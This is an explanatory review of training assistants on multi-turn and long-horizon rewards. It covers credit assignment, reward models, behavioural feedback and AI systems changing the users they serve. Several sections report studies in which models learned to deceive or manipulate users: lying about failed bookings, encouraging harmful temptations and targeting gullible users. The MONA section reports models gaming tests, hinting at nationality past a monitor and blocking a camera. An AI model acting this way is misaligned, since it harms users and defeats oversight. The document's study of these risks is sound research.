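Credit assignment is the task of working out which step of a trajectory caused its final result. Suppose the sales request is one turn in a 20-turn conversation, and each of the other 19 turns adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the final score. A developer who could score the sales turn separately would need about 50 conversations with each action to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.31 gap between asking and guessing. With only the total score, the developer would need about 820 conversations with each action.

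Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the final score among the turns without any labels for individual turns. Their method, ITPO, works as follows:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated user, and the finished conversation receives a score $R$ between 0 and 1.
2. A second copy of the model, $\pi_\phi$, learns to predict $R$. Its prediction rises when it gives the assistant's words a higher probability than a fixed reference model does.
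3. For each turn $k$, the method adds up these differences in log-probability to get a turn score, $S_k$.
4. In the normalised version, each turn receives a share of $R$ that depends on its turn score:

$$S_k = \beta \sum_{\text{tokens in turn } k} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}, \qquad r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{S_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}}$$

If three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with $R = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, they receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very small $\eta$ gives everything to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large one divides the reward equally.

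The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks and compared several ways of crediting the outcome to individual turns. The table shows results for one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms they tried.

| Credit for each turn | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: tokens | Documents: BLEU | Medical advice: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full outcome | 29.1% | 1,440 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
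| A random share | 30.0% | 1,180 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A share chosen by a judge model | 28.9% | 1,240 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5% | 620 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues report a 34.4 per cent improvement in mathematics over giving every turn the full outcome, measured by a score that subtracts a penalty for length. The score rose by 7.5 points, of which 3.4 came from accuracy and the rest from shorter replies. The gain in document writing is more convincing evidence of better quality, because BLEU rose by more than 7 points, although the replies became longer.

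Three experts picked the best and worst turns in each of 32 conversations to test whether the turn scores matched human judgment. The normalised method matched 48 of the 64 choices, where chance would give 16. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, so a strong judge model can identify important turns better than the normalised method. The training comparison used the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B as its judge because calling a larger model during training is slow and expensive.

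Dividing the credit wrongly between turns can teach the assistant the wrong behaviour. In two of the three algorithms, the training signal for a turn depends on that turn's share of the credit and not on what later turns earn. If a clarifying question led to a final score of 0.85 and got 20 per cent of the credit, it would earn 0.17. If a direct guess led to an average final score of 0.54 and got 60 per cent, it would earn 0.32. The assistant would learn to guess, even though the final scores were accurate.

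SWEET-RL reduces noise in another way, by giving extra information to the critic, the model that estimates how good each turn is. In the sales example, a critic given the year the user wants would score a right guess at 1 and a wrong guess at −0.15 (its average result at $q = 0.5$) before the user reacts. This removes about half of the variance in the score for guessing. The average score is still 0.54, so asking keeps its advantage. Such a critic can still reward a question because it only scores the assistant's replies, whereas the Oracle in *Mind2Dialogue* writes the replies itself. However, logs of real users rarely include the extra information.

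IterPO does not divide the outcome. Jiang and colleagues estimate its Q-values from many logged conversations, so the noise from other turns averages out. The table gives averages over their six negotiation games.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.47 |
| Policy-gradient training (PPO) on whole conversations, with a learned value estimate | 0.47 |
| Labelling messages good or bad by whether the conversation ended in agreement | 0.55 |
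| Training each turn as a separate problem | 0.56 |
| IterPO | 0.62 |

The crude labels did about as well as separate turns, and in the game about camping supplies they scored 0.54 against IterPO's 0.45. Jiang and colleagues expect Q-values to be harder to estimate when conversations are very long or unpredictable. The method also needs some early successes, because if the initial model almost never reaches an agreement, nearly every return is zero and the Q-values can't be used to tell better replies from worse ones.

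A good final result can also hide poor individual steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents only on the outcomes of whole tasks. In a multi-turn coding task, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Given the same situation, the trained model chose a better next step than the original model in only 46.8 per cent of cases, but in 67.3 per cent of cases just after an error. Training had mainly taught it to recover from mistakes, and its advantage shrank or disappeared when it had fewer turns to recover.

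These tasks involved no people, but the pattern is worrying for joint work because an assistant that relies on recovery needs to be told what went wrong. A program returns an error message every time, whereas a user with $q = 0.5$ misses half of the assistant's mistakes.

Scoring each step helped Zhu and colleagues in a small grid game, where they could calculate each step's exact value. In a tool-use benchmark without exact values, methods that estimated each step's credit did no better under tight turn limits than training on the outcome alone. Varying the number of turns allowed during training worked better, improving results across different limits and reducing the decline in step quality. For conversations, exact step values are available only in toy examples such as guess-or-ask, so outcome-based Q-values with fresh data in every round are probably the best general option at present.

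### Judging a whole conversation

All these methods need a score for the finished conversation, which usually has to come from a reward model. Most reward models learn from comparisons that provide little information about whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that common preference datasets contain mostly single turns, or conversations that are identical until the last reply. A reward model can fit this data without learning to detect that an assistant contradicted itself eight turns earlier.

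To address this, the researchers generated pairs of conversations that differ throughout. A language model continued a real conversation for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the better version, the assistant answered the user. In the worse version, it answered a slightly altered request at every turn, so each reply read well but didn't address what the user had asked. The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on the combined data.

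In a test, the reward model trained with the extra data chose the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without that data. No people judged the conversations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had also generated the training pairs and played the user in the test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's own biases. Accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, also rose slightly, from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent. However, the faults in the worse training conversations are all visible in the transcript, so training on them doesn't prepare a reward model for a wrong figure that looks exactly like a right one.

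In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of conversations that mix text and images. Thirty full-time annotators produced 32,459 preference labels covering four qualities of single turns and five of whole conversations. The researchers then compared several leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the human labels.

| Task for the judge model | Single turns | Whole conversations |
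|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Agreement on which of two is better | 50 to 54% | 51 to 55% |

Random guessing would match people's preferences on 50 per cent of pairs. A judge that is right 53 per cent of the time, with purely random errors, would need over 1,000 comparisons to show which of two assistants people prefer. If its errors favour a particular style, more comparisons only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Chen, Hong and colleagues found such biases, including a preference for whichever answer came first.

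These were models from 2024 and 2025 on an unusual task, and newer ones may be better judges. The same models scored 4.38 out of 5, close to human level, at recognising whether a conversation had completed its crucial steps. This suggests asking a judge specific questions, such as whether the assistant found out which year the user meant, rather than for an overall verdict. The study also found that reward models trained on people's judgements of single turns captured human preferences better than those trained on overall judgements. Their accuracy declined for turns further beyond those in the training data.

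### What interaction logs leave out

Data from real interactions would avoid some problems of simulated conversations and artificial labelling tasks. Public collections now include chatbot logs, software tasks taken from GitHub and, in SWE-chat (2026), sessions between coding agents and real users. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the trajectory objective, object that these collections mainly record which tasks people bring, what was said and what agents can do. They do not directly show whether a model's behaviour improves collaboration over a long period. For example, a log can show that a developer stopped asking for explanations, but not whether she had learned the code base or given up reading the code.

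The workshop behind their paper identified this as part of a wider problem. The participants, who met in September 2025 and came from 43 institutions in eight countries, described three groups of barriers:

- **Theory.** The most common complaint was that there is too little theory of human-AI interaction. The relevant knowledge is spread across several fields, and AI systems change quickly.
- **Access to real settings.** Many problems appear only in deployed systems, but companies hold most of the data from these systems and do not publish it.
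- **Evaluation.** Researchers lack standard measures, good interaction data, interactive test environments and studies that follow people over time.

The participants had applied to attend a meeting on human-AI teams, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many named each barrier, so the list is a summary of expert opinion rather than a measurement. It matches the experiments on multi-turn training, which mostly use simulated users and conversations of a few turns.

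Chen and colleagues want future rewards to cover properties of the interaction itself, such as whether people rely on the system as much as its reliability warrants, how the two divide the work and how they recover from failures. They draw on research about human teams, which separates trust into beliefs about a partner's competence, benevolence and integrity. Perceived competence mainly affects whether people delegate tasks or accept results, while perceived benevolence and integrity affect whether they share information. A single trust rating would merge these beliefs, even though an assistant that withholds bad news might look competent and still not deserve trust. Chen and colleagues leave open whether developers should ask users about these things or infer them from behaviour.

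### Acceptance, edits and return visits

Behaviour is an attractive source of feedback because products already record whether users keep a suggestion, change it or come back the next day, so users don't have to fill in a form. The guess-or-ask example shows how misleading the most obvious of these signals can be. The table gives the share of reports that users accept without correction, assuming that they always accept the figures after answering a question.

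| Checking rate | Accepted after a guess | Accepted after asking | True advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | −0.03 |

At $q = 0.5$, acceptance happens to rank the two actions correctly. But as users check less, acceptance favours asking less strongly, even though asking matters more. It favours asking most strongly when users check everything, which is the only row where guessing is better, and shows no difference between the two actions when users check nothing, where asking matters most.

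A user's edits give some detail about a draft's faults, since a rewritten paragraph suggests a bigger problem than a changed comma. But if a report has no edits, it may be correct, or the user may not have read it. Some edits also reflect the user's taste or new ideas rather than a fault in the draft.

Return visits can reflect errors discovered after the conversation, but they are a weak signal about any particular reply. If 80 per cent of users return, a developer needs about 25,000 users for each version of the assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of one percentage point in that rate. People also return because their employer pays for the product or because they can no longer do the work without it, so the return rate can be high even when users have lost skills and the pair's work is worse as a result.

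Some companies can train on a recorded outcome instead. Jiang and colleagues suggest releasing each new model to a share of users and tracking results such as purchases. A purchase is much easier to record than a correct report, but making the sale is the seller's goal and may not be the customer's. For coding, Chen and colleagues state that users' acceptance of the code is not enough.

Behavioural signals can still do much of the work if the developer checks a random sample of interactions against what the user wanted. In the sales example, the logs show that users correct 20 per cent of guessed reports and leave 80 per cent alone. Suppose the developer then asks the users behind 30 uncorrected reports which year they meant. Seven or eight of the reports would typically turn out to be wrong, far more than one would expect if the true error rate were the 5.6 per cent at which guessing and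 asking are equally good. With the true rate of a quarter, the value of guessing is

$$0.8\,(0.75 - 0.25) + 0.2 \cdot 0.7 = 0.54$$

The sample has to be random, because users who volunteer for a check are probably more careful than the rest. The developer has to repeat the checks after each round of training, since a new policy makes different errors. Checking a sales figure takes a minute, but whether code is maintainable may become clear only months later, when someone has to change it.

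## When the AI changes the person it is rewarded for helping

Even an accurate measurement of how carefully people check may become outdated, because the assistant's behaviour affects their checking. Suppose the assistant learns to add a line like "I have verified these figures", and users who used to notice half of its wrong answers now notice only a tenth. The table shows the value of guessing the calendar year. The measured value counts an unnoticed error as a success.

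| Checking rate | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.268 |

The assistant's measured return has risen by 0.048 per request, while its true return has fallen by 0.272. The general argument has three premises:

1. The AI's actions affect the person's later beliefs, trust and wants.
2. These affect the rewards that the developer measures later.
3. Training favours policies with a higher measured return over the whole interaction.

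Training will reinforce behaviour that changes the person if the model happens to try that behaviour during training and the change raises later rewards by more than the reward lost in causing it. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no plan to manipulate anyone.

The incentive to include the reassuring line depends on the horizon. If the line annoys users and lowers the return on the first request by 0.2, later gains in measured return make up for that loss within five more requests. By 20 requests after the first, the measured return is up by 0.76 and the true return is down by 5.64. An objective that counted only the first request would include only the loss of 0.2, so the assistant would learn to leave the line out.

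The conclusion that training will make users careless depends on a faulty measurement as well as on the premises. The premises are hard to dispute, and the case for a trajectory objective itself relies on the first one. But with accurate rewards, the assistant gains nothing when users check less, because guessing is then worth less and asking stays at 0.85. It could even gain by making users more careful, since guessing is worth 0.88 when they notice every error, although these payoffs ignore the time users spend checking. Better measurement therefore helps when the assistant changes what people notice, but not when it changes what they want, because the accurate reward then changes too.

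### Decision processes with changing rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained for her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat vegetables. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

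To analyse such cases, they define a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has states $s$ and actions $a$, as before, and a cognitive state $\omega$, which covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate events. Both kinds of state can change in response to the AI:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \omega_{t+1} \mid s_t, \omega_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state $\omega$ has its own reward function, $R_\omega(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. In an assistance game $\omega$ is fixed, but here it can change. The analysis assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how the AI's actions lead from one to another, so any remaining difficulty is not due to missing information.

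A difficulty remains because any of the reward functions can score the same event. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his former self. Bob the conspiracy theorist and Bob's former self score these actions differently.

| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
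| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his former self and the interaction lasts ten steps. The totals depend on whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Converting him is then the better policy in any interaction of three or more steps. If only his final view counts, converting him is better even in a one-step interaction.

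Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, although her numbers are the same as those of Bob the conspiracy theorist. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or fail to get Diana exercising.

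Favouring a person's earlier preferences doesn't prevent influence either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then dislikes every day of it.

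When an assistant and a person act together, the assistant may have a reason to get in the person's way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the Overcooked kitchen game in which people come to enjoy whichever task they do. A person who loves handling onions gets three points of enjoyment per soup, one for each onion, while a person who loves handling plates gets one. If the person starts out loving plates, an assistant rewarded for her enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions. An assistant rewarded according to her original preferences has a reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she starts to like them.

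Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone decides how to score a complete trajectory, a DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary decision process whose state includes the history. With a joint reward that depends on history, the trajectory objective can therefore count Bob's first view, his last or any mixture, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one.

Existing training methods implicitly choose which preferences to count. Recommender systems that add up clicks use people's preferences at each moment. RLHF is closer to using their final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. A reward model that stays fixed throughout long conversations uses the preferences people had when the developer collected the data. If a user of a therapy chatbot endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that time, the chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns.

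### Training on simulated approval

Training on user feedback can quickly produce harmful behaviour, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, training made its well-rated replies more likely, and the updated model began the next round.

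| Situation | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation | 1 | Encourage it |
| A user wants a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | 2 | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks political questions | 1 | Agree, however extreme the user's views |

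The model had received safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

The third situation tests the influence argument most closely, because an early message changes what the user does and the result affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since the simulation gives users a good experience when they take the harmful step. In the therapy and political conversations, the model exploited tendencies that users already had, and needed only one reply to do so. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not noticeably more harmful than with one or two steps. The experiment therefore shows that short horizons can be dangerous, but does not establish how much worse long ones are.

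In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to behave properly with everyone else. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers left those hints out.

Harm of this kind barely changes average scores. Suppose corrections annoy users more than before, so that a noticed error is worth 0.5 instead of 0.7. The measured value of guessing is then $1 - 0.2q$. The assistant scores best by asking users who notice everything (0.85 against 0.8) and guessing for users who notice nothing (1 against 0.85). If 2 per cent of users notice nothing and the rest notice everything, the average true return falls only from 0.85 to 0.837, even though it falls from 0.85 to 0.2 for the users who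 notice nothing.

Williams and colleagues found the same difficulty with standard tests. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often didn't change, and for the model that targeted 2 per cent of users they were the same as before training. Adding safety data to the training set improved the test scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better overall, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started to talk users out of travelling. When the researchers let a model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem.

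No real users took part, partly for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the claim that training on approval can produce answers that mislead real people, but it doesn't show a lasting change in those people.

### Effects of use and effects of training

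Using an assistant can also change people even if nobody trained it on their feedback. They may check its work less because it has been reliable, or lose skill from lack of practice, as in the earlier table of human-alone scores. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes the AI's actions from the structure of the interaction, which designers choose. For instance, a product that inserts figures straight into a report may discourage users from checking them, regardless of which model it uses.

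A developer could tell these effects apart by randomly assigning people to groups and later giving everyone the same reports with planted errors. The results here are invented.

| Group | Errors noticed after three months |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% |
| Assistant before training on user feedback | 60% |
| Assistant after training on user feedback | 40% |

If the interface is the same for both versions, using the original assistant lowers the checking rate by 20 points, and the extra training lowers it by another 20. A company that compared only the first and last groups would wrongly attribute the whole 40-point drop to the extra training. If it compared only the two versions, it would miss the 20 points that came from using the original assistant.

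A drop in checking isn't always harmful. If the assistant's error rate falls from 40 to 4 per cent while the checking rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of reports with an unnoticed error falls from 20 to 3.6 per cent. The user has good reason to check less, but checking so rarely becomes dangerous if the assistant later gets worse or the user takes on work where it is less reliable.

The studies of real people that Kanwal and Tran cite mostly measure the effects of using a digital system. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who deactivated Facebook consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In creative work, access to generative AI improved individual performance but made people's output less diverse as a group.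 None of these studies compares two versions of an assistant trained for different rewards, so they can't show how much a training objective contributes to such changes.

Kanwal and Tran also warn of emotional dependence on AI therapists and AI romantic partners, but for this they cite a newspaper article and a review of ethical problems in mental health care, not experiments.

### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

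The influence argument relies on later rewards, so one remedy is to leave them out of training. Carroll and colleagues find that this works only partly. With a shorter horizon, a system can't learn manipulation that takes many steps, and it has less time to gain reward from any change it causes. But some influence is rewarded at once. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A very short horizon would also exclude the later rewards that give a system reason to ask clarifying questions.

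Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of foresight without rewarding the AI for what it causes later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how useful each action will be, and the AI receives this prediction in place of the later rewards:

$$\text{ordinary training: } \max_a\; r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\big] \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a\; r(s_t, a) + r^{A}(s_t, a)$$

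The approval $r^A$ must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the guess-or-ask example, asking a question immediately reduces the reward by 0.15, but an overseer who expects the assistant to use the answer adds approval of 1, so asking still earns a total of 0.85. The reward for the reassuring line about verified figures no longer rises when careless users fail to complain. However, the assistant is still rewarded for the line if the overseer mistakes it for a sensible way to build trust.

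Training on one output at a time is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to change the user. IterPO also optimises single responses, but its scores come from recorded outcomes. If users complain less after the AI reassures them, the Q-value of reassuring them goes up. CollabLLM's simulated futures have the same effect if the simulated user can be reassured.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their causal model, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but no later states or rewards. An agent with ordinary training also has an incentive to control later states and rewards. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

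They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the two settings with language models, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both methods the same feedback.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

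In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

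The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents with long horizons learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with very noisy approval, it could do the task without cheating at some horizon.

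A further test confirmed that approval has to be independent of outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the result a frozen copy of the model achieved using it. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still trained on one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to simulated hindsight, the method behind RLHS. Hindsight can expose errors that users missed, but it also rewards the AI for shaping what happens between the action and the rating.

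None of the three settings included a person whose beliefs or wants could change. The agents influenced tests, a summary and a camera, which is analogous to influencing a user but much simpler. MONA also can't stop an AI from getting a high reward for a single bad action, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. Williams and colleagues' one-turn conversations had no later rewards to remove, so a shorter horizon would have changed nothing, and only a better judge than the user would have helped.

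The main objection to MONA is that the AI gives up good plans the overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, experts at first took it for a mistake, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems posed limited risks. The loss may be smaller for an assistant that works with people than in Go, because a plan the overseer can't follow is also harder for a user to check, and explaining itself is part of the assistant's job.

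### Comparing every policy with doing nothing

Another remedy allows influence only if all of a person's possible selves would accept it. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\omega(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\omega(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \omega$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The designer doesn't have to decide how much each self counts, and a teacher or therapist may still change people as long as every self prefers the result to having no help.

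In Bob's case, only inaction passes this rule, because his original self loses 110 points compared with doing nothing every time the system shows him conspiracy content. That seems right for Bob, but by the same calculation the trainer can never nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many areas, and add that this might be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

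The rule can also reject a policy because of preferences the user may never have. Suppose the user in the sales example would earn 0.7 by looking up the figures herself, so asking, at 0.85, is an improvement. If some other policy could make her so impatient that she would value the same exchange at only 0.6, asking fails the test. It fails even if the assistant would never make her impatient, because the condition covers every state that any policy could produce.

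Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing is the wrong standard when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a product people already use. Without the assistant, the user might work alone, ask a colleague or use a competitor's assistant, and each alternative gives a different baseline.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how the systems may do so. The AI would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints.

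| Constraint | What the AI should avoid |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Adding to conflict between short-term wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Results that the person later regrets |
| Bounded influence | Moving preferences too far or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Increasing the factual errors behind a person's preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options when it is unsure what the person wants |

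For bounded influence, they compare the person's average preference state under the AI's policy $\pi$ with the average under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\omega_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\omega_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

The function $d$ measures distance, $B$ limits the total change and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the difference at any one step. The baseline depends on the setting. For an educational assistant, it could be a human tutor, which avoids treating all learning as suspicious.

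Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not fixed the distance measures, the limits or the baseline, and they report no experiment. These choices determine what the constraint permits. If an assistant lowers the checking rate from 0.5 to 0.1 for 20 requests, the total change is 8, and whether that is acceptable depends on $B$. If a developer averages over all users, a chatbot that pushes half of them to the political left and half equally far to the right appears to have no influence. The developer would have to apply the limit to each person, but nobody can observe how that person would have changed without the AI.

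Some constraints make up for weaknesses in others. The converted Bob fully endorses his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect him. Epistemic integrity would, if the conspiracy theories are false. Epistemic integrity is also the easiest of the five to test in the sales example. A developer can ask users how often they think the assistant is wrong and compare their answers with the actual error rate. If users of a reassuring assistant think it is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the actual figure is 40 per cent, the reassurance has made their beliefs less accurate and fails the test.

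The last constraint uses empowerment, which Myers, Ellis and colleagues used as a reward for assistants. Researchers often measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If a user can choose among four equally likely options and each leads to a different result, her choice carries 2 bits of information about the result. If the assistant removes two of the options, her choice carries only 1 bit. Rewarding empowerment therefore discourages an AI from taking control of the outcome.

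However, the sales assistant could make its user careless without reducing her empowerment in this sense. She can still correct the report at any time, so her available actions have the same effects as before, but she no longer sees a reason to take them. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and say that empowerment has to depend on a person's beliefs and preferences as well as the outside world. That brings back the unobserved quantities that made the other constraints hard to apply.

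People don't always want more options. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, she wanted it to limit her options. An assistant rewarded for keeping her options open would have a reason to ignore that request. Kanwal and Tran avoid part of this objection by giving empowerment priority only when the AI is unsure what the person wants, but a change of mind like Alice's creates that kind of uncertainty.

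### Whether the risks count against the objective

Chen and colleagues, who propose rewarding an AI for the results of joint work, concede that it may shape users' beliefs, trust, attention or reliance in ways that users never endorsed. It might withhold information, as in the games where the best assistant hides something, or make users sceptical, because this improves performance in the long run. They argue that such risks strengthen the case for rigorous academic study.

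The reply is convincing as a case for research. Optimising only single outputs wouldn't remove the danger, since one-turn training was enough to produce a therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour. People's reliance on the AI and their skills may also change with use, whatever objective the developer chose, and researchers need to study whole interactions to detect this because single-output scores don't measure it.

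The case for training deployed assistants on long-horizon rewards is weaker. Researchers can use existing assistants to run studies that plant errors, compare randomly assigned groups and track how well people perform unaided. If a developer trains an assistant on the results of months of interaction before those measurements are available, the developer can't tell whether a rising return comes from better work or from users who have stopped noticing mistakes.
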